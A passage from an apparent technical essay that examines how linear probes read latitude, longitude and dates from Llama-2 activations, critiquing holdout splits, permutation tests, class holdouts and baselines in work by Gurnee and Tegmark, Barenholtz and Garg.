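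Proximity error, unlike R², also depends on how many other predictions lie near the true position. A probe that misses a Mongolian town by 1,500 km may still have a low proximity error because few other predictions lie that close to the town, while R² reflects the full 1,500 km.

Gurnee and Tegmark interpret their results favourably because the probe moves held-out blocks in the right direction, whereas Barenholtz's scores depend on absolute position. A probe that moved every held-out block in the right direction but only half as far as it should would support Gurnee and Tegmark's interpretation but score badly on Barenholtz's test.

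Shrinkage toward the training mean can't explain all the errors in absolute position. The Llama-2-7B probe has an R² of 0.78 for year of death on a random split. The most recent period lies roughly 600 years from the mean of the others, so a single noisy feature with a reliability of 0.78 would misplace it by about 130 years. The measured error is 337 years. The gap is much larger for the Americas, which lie about 140 degrees of longitude from the mean of the other continents. A feature with a reliability of 0.89 should misplace them by about 15 degrees, but the median error is 152.5 degrees.

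### How a perfect globe could fail the test

An error of this size might seem to prove that Llama-2 has no map, but longitude is a poor target for a linear probe. Suppose a model stores every place on the equator exactly, as a point on a circle, with one number for the cosine of its longitude and one for the sine. A researcher trains a probe on places spread evenly from 0 to 150 degrees east. The best linear fit is

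$$\hat{\theta}=75^\circ+67.9^\circ\times\sin(\theta-75^\circ)$$

which is a weighted sum of the two stored numbers plus a constant. On new places in the same range, R² is 0.99. For a place at 85 degrees west, the formula gives 52 degrees east, an error of 137 degrees, even though the representation has no error at all. The probe fails because longitude is nearly a straight-line function of the stored numbers on one side of the globe and bends away on the other.

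Predicting held-out positions in three dimensions, as Konkol and colleagues did with word vectors, would avoid this. If the model represented places as points on a perfect globe, a probe trained on half the world could place the other half exactly. Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Barenholtz reports such a test on Llama-2.

Latitude rises steadily from south to north and doesn't have this problem, so Barenholtz's latitude errors are harder to excuse. The probe on Llama-2-7B missed held-out Europe by 34 degrees, which is about the difference in latitude between Paris and Niger and roughly the error a constant guess would give. Canada, Japan and the northern United States were in the training data, so the probe had seen many places at European latitudes.

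This result shows that the probe wasn't reading a single latitude direction that works everywhere. It had learned from the other four continents which features go with north and south, and those relationships didn't hold in Europe. British spelling, for example, goes with the southern hemisphere if the training data includes Australia, New Zealand and South Africa but not Britain. The high R² on random splits therefore depends partly on having places from each continent in the training set.

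But the failure depends on the probe as well as the model. Thousands of combinations of features may fit the four training continents about equally well, and nothing in the fit favours one that would also work on the fifth. Llama-2 could contain a usable latitude direction that ridge regression missed because it relied on stronger regional clues. To show that no such direction exists, a researcher would have to search with more than one kind of probe and on models larger than Llama-2-7B.

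### Rearranging the map by blocks

Block permutation tests whether the activations fit the true arrangement of regions better than a false one. The ordinary shuffle of coordinates instead scatters neighbouring towns across the world, so any representation that puts neighbours together will fit the true coordinates better than the shuffled ones.

Zhang and colleagues used the method on their solar farms. It has four steps.

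1. Divide the items into compact spatial blocks and find the centre of each.
2. Exchange the centres among the blocks at random, and move each item with its block, so that it keeps its distance and direction from the centre.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the rearranged coordinates, including the choice of λ, and record the held-out error.
4. Do this 999 times and count how often a rearranged map gives an error as low as the true one.

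The p-value follows the same formula as in the *Dead Salmons* preprint, with rearranged maps in place of randomized networks. With ridge regression, Zhang and colleagues obtained 0.001, the smallest possible value with 999 rearranged maps, because none of those maps was as easy to predict from the satellite vectors as the true one.

A low p-value means the match between embeddings and map is very unlikely to be luck. It doesn't mean the error is small or that the embeddings store coordinates. Zhang and colleagues don't claim either, and they note that their results may partly reflect patterns specific to a country or their dataset.

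Applying the method to Llama-2, with countries as the blocks, would directly address the worry about country labels. In the invented example of Arvia, Belmark and Corland, a probe scores about as well on a false arrangement as on the true one. If the activations of neighbouring countries resemble each other, the probe should score higher on the true arrangement than on nearly all the false ones, most clearly when it has to predict countries missing from its training data. Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Barenholtz ran this test.

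Some countries have far more places than others, so swapping the United States with Malta changes the spread of the coordinates. R² would therefore be a fairer statistic than error in kilometres. Static embeddings might well pass this test too, because neighbouring countries share vocabulary. Running the same rearrangements on GloVe or on vectors for Wikipedia articles would show whether Llama-2's activations match the true map any better than word associations do.

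## Testing on kinds of entity the probe never saw

Gurnee and Tegmark's lists mix several kinds of entity, such as cities, lakes and buildings, and one probe covers them all. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that such a probe could be combining a separate feature for each kind. The model might encode city latitudes along one direction in its activations and lake latitudes along an unrelated one, in which case it has no general latitude feature. The way to test for this is to hold out a whole kind of entity rather than a country, because holding out a country leaves cities and lakes from everywhere else in the training data.

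### How one probe can add up two directions

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. The model stores a city's latitude in the first and a lake's latitude in the second, and sets the other number to zero.

| Place | Activation | True latitude | Trained on both kinds | Trained on cities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern city | 20, 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Northern city | 60, 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
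| Southern lake | 0, 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Northern lake | 0, 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

A random split puts both cities and lakes in the training data. The probe then gives each number a weight of 1 and predicts the latitude of every new city and lake perfectly, just as it would if the model had a single latitude feature.

If the probe is trained only on cities, the second number is always zero in training. The weight on that number has no effect on the training error, so the ridge penalty sets the weight to zero. The probe therefore puts both lakes on the equator, and its R² on the lakes is −4.

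The two directions could also overlap partly. If their cosine similarity is 0.5, a probe trained on cities predicts half of each lake's latitude, or 10 and 30 degrees. The order is right, but R² is still slightly negative. Ranking a held-out class correctly therefore shows that the directions overlap, but not that they are the same.

### Results for held-out classes

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes that each left out one class of entity, and averaged the proximity error (lower is better) over the held-out classes. The "ordinary" columns give the error on test items from the same classes when the probe's training data included them.

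| Dataset | 7B, ordinary | 7B, held out | 70B, ordinary | 70B, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.120 | 0.151 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States places | 0.206 | 0.262 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | 0.313 | 0.367 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.224 | 0.305 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.199 | 0.289 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

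All the held-out errors are below 0.5, the error of random predictions, and the authors conclude that the probes "largely generalize across entity types", with songs, films and books as the main exception. For Llama-2-70B, holding out a class reduces the probe's advantage over random predictions by about 9% on world places and on United States places. The reduction is 33% for songs, films and books, but it is also above 20% for headlines and for New York City, so songs, films and books are less exceptional than the authors suggest.

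On United States places, probes also generalize better to unseen classes of entity when they read the larger model. Going from 7B to 70B lowers the error on held-out classes by 0.059, but on held-out states by only 0.004.

The results are good evidence against completely separate directions for each class. They don't show whether the probe reads country labels, because a feature for "is in France" would work as well for French lakes as for French cities. A class holdout keeps every country in the training data, which is probably why it is so much easier than holding out a continent.

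Gurnee and Tegmark say in a footnote that they never held out a class that makes up most of a dataset, such as populated places on the world list or songs on the entertainment list. So all the held-out world places were natural features or structures, and the probe always had cities and towns to learn from. Holding out the majority class would have removed most of the training data, but keeping it in leaves open whether a probe trained only on lakes and buildings could locate cities. A researcher could test this by holding out the cities and comparing the result with that of a probe trained on an equally small random sample of all the places.

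The same paper has a second kind of evidence that doesn't depend on holding anything out. The individual neurons that track location or date do so for every kind of entity in the datasets. These neurons' weights weren't fitted by a regression on coordinates, so the regression can't have combined separate features for cities and lakes. If a neuron adds two directions together, the model itself has combined them, and later layers receive one signal for both. However, the authors chose these neurons for their similarity to a probe trained on every kind of entity, which made them more likely to find neurons that respond to every kind.

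### When the order is right but the dates are shifted

The probe did poorly when songs, films or books were held out, but Gurnee and Tegmark say in a second footnote that the Spearman correlation remained high, though they give no figure. They suggest that the probe gets the order of the titles roughly right but shifts the dates of the whole class, because the different kinds of title aren't spread evenly over time.

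R² penalizes such an offset heavily. If b is the average error, s² is the variance of the errors around that average, and σ² is the variance of the true dates, then

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{b^2+s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the films in a held-out class are spread evenly from 1950 to 2020, and a probe dates every film the same number of years too late. The proximity errors here are calculated by comparing the held-out films with one another.

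| Offset | Spearman correlation | R² | Proximity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 years | 1 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 10 years | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 20 years | 1 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 30 years | 1 | −1.20 | 0.49 |

Shifting every prediction by 30 years keeps the films in the right order, but makes the proximity error almost as bad as random guessing and R² negative. An offset of about a decade, on top of the probe's usual errors, could account for the 0.271 in the results above. If each class had a completely separate date direction, the Spearman correlation would have been about zero. The entertainment result therefore supports a shared date direction, even though its proximity error rose the most.

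However, differences in date alone can't easily produce so large an offset. As with held-out continents, noise in the feature pulls predictions toward the training mean. But with a reliability of 0.885 (the 70B probe's R² on these titles), predictions for a class that is on average 15 years newer than the training titles would average less than 2 years too early.

A more likely cause is that the activations also encode the kind of entity, since their first few principal components separate the kinds. If the activations for all books differ from those for all songs by the same vector, the probe's weights turn that difference into a fixed number of years. Training on books can adjust the weights to cancel this shift, but training only on songs and films does not penalize it.

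Reporting the Spearman correlation for every held-out class would separate offsets in the predicted dates from errors in their order. One could also estimate the offset from a few dated titles in the held-out class, subtract it and recompute R² on the rest. This would also show whether the probe gets the spacing of the dates right, which a rank correlation ignores.

### Titles by one creator, buildings in one complex

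The ordinary split can also make a probe look better than it is if test items are closely related to training items. If 16 of an author's 20 books are in the training set, a probe can learn a typical date for the author's name and apply it to the other four. Suppose release dates have a standard deviation of 20 years overall and 8 years among the works of one creator. A predictor that recognized only the creator would then have an R² of 1 − 64/400, or 0.84, which is higher than the published 0.788 for Llama-2-7B. The problem is even clearer for buildings in one complex, such as a university or an airport, because their coordinates are almost the same.

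Gurnee and Tegmark's released splits group titles by creator and buildings by complex, so the 0.788 can't come from dates that the probe memorized for individual creators.

Grouping lowers a spelling baseline's score only to the extent that the baseline relies on clues specific to one group. A creator's name is such a clue, which is consistent with Garg's low spelling floor of 0.16 for titles. On the New York list, the floor is still 0.33 despite the grouping. Garg attributes this to borough names and numbers that recur across complexes, so a decoder can learn what "Brooklyn" implies from one housing project and apply it to another.

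Grouped splits stop the probe from memorizing creators, but the language model's activations may still encode when each creator was active. If Llama-2 represented every Stephen King title with the same mid-career date, the probe could score well on a grouped split without any information about individual books. Country labels raise the same problem. Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Garg reports the equivalent check, which is the correlation between predicted and true dates within each creator's works.

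The other four lists have no such grouping, although they also contain related items; several headlines may cover one event, for instance. Such leakage seems to matter little for headlines. Holding out an entire year removes nearly all the coverage of the same events, but it raised the 70B model's proximity error by only 0.018.

### Well-known and obscure entities

Famous and obscure entities are also different kinds, and most datasets favour the famous ones. *there is a globe in your llm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a dataset that favours them more than most. Its author probed Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the world places list after removing about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model answered wrongly when asked which country they were in. On held-out places, the average error was 535 miles, measured in a straight line through the Earth.

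Such a filter makes sense for studying how a model represents places it knows. But it also guarantees that the model can name the country of every remaining place, and accurate country labels alone are enough for a high R². The filtered score is therefore no evidence about performance on an ordinary list of places, and the filter makes it harder to rule out that the probe is reading only country labels.

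To measure the fame of places, Godey and colleagues counted how often country names occur in Pythia's training text. They did not count each place's own name, because some place names are also ordinary words. Uses of the word "fully", for example, would inflate the count for the Swiss town of Fully. Country counts, however, do not capture differences in fame between a country's capital and its villages.

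Barenholtz scored test items with a Wikipedia2Vec entity vector separately from those without one, which allows a rough comparison of individual entities. R² was 0.13 to 0.28 lower for the items without a vector, depending on the representation and the target.

| Representation | Latitude, with / without | Longitude, with / without | Year of death, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.48 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.40 |
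| fastText, averaged | 0.59 / 0.43 | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 0.47 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.57 | 0.73 / 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.68 |

For historical figures, most of the drop in R² comes from the narrower range of death years among those without a vector. Death years have a standard deviation of 396 years in that group and 482 in the rest, so the same error in years gives a lower R². The root-mean-square error implied by the scores is about 250 years for Pythia-2.8B on both groups. Llama-2-7B's error rises only from about 204 to 224 years, and the errors of the two sets of word vectors are slightly smaller on the figures without a vector. Measured in years, only Llama-2-7B is less accurate on the more obscure figures, perhaps because it encodes more information than the others about the famous ones.

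The same conversion for places would require knowing the spread of the coordinates in each group. The drops in longitude are large, but a narrower spread may explain part of them too, if the places without a vector are concentrated in fewer regions.

Fame is also correlated with date on the list of historical figures. The limit of 350 people per decade rarely excludes anyone from the ancient world. Barenholtz's earliest block, from 935 BC to AD 1150, has only about 33 figures per decade, while his blocks after 1385 have about 350. A minor Roman official could therefore make the list more easily than a minor Victorian one, and a probe could use signs of obscurity as a clue to an early date.

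None of these comparisons is a true holdout, because the probes were trained on famous and obscure entities together. Training a probe only on famous places and testing it on obscure ones would show whether the model uses the same directions for both.

### Simple baselines on the same class splits

A probe's success on a held-out class is evidence of more than spelling or word associations only if baselines that use those cues do worse on the same class. The baselines may well perform about as well as the probe. "Iowa's" means the same thing in the name of a county as in the name of a lake, and a Welsh name suggests Wales whether it belongs to a village or a railway station, so spelling and averaged word vectors should both transfer. For historical figures, the unchanged error of 0.149 is especially weak evidence. If the classes are occupations, as the dataset suggests, people from the same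 era share naming habits across classes, so a spelling baseline would probably transfer almost perfectly too.

No published study appears to have run either baseline on held-out classes of places or dated entities. Garg used only the released splits for these datasets, and Barenholtz says his claims don't extend to the cross-entity results.

The closest experiment concerns probes for whether a statement is true. Garg trained a decoder on the wording of number comparisons, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", then tested it on Spanish–English translations and compared it with probes that Marks and Tegmark had published for Llama-2. Wording alone predicted the truth of new number comparisons with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score on them means little. On the translations, the same kind of decoder fell to 0.49, which is chance, while the published probes still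 reached 0.97, so their score there is good evidence.

The clues a probe relies on can also reverse when the kind of statement changes. A decoder trained only on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because a large first number makes the first kind true and the second false. The published probe on Llama-2-13B did almost as badly, with an accuracy of 0.07, while the one on the 70B model scored 0.55.

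Place names are less suited to this kind of test than statements about numbers, because their clues should mean the same thing across classes. The probe and the baselines would need the same training classes and the same correction for an offset in the held-out class. Otherwise a baseline could score worse than the probe merely because it dates every book a decade too late.
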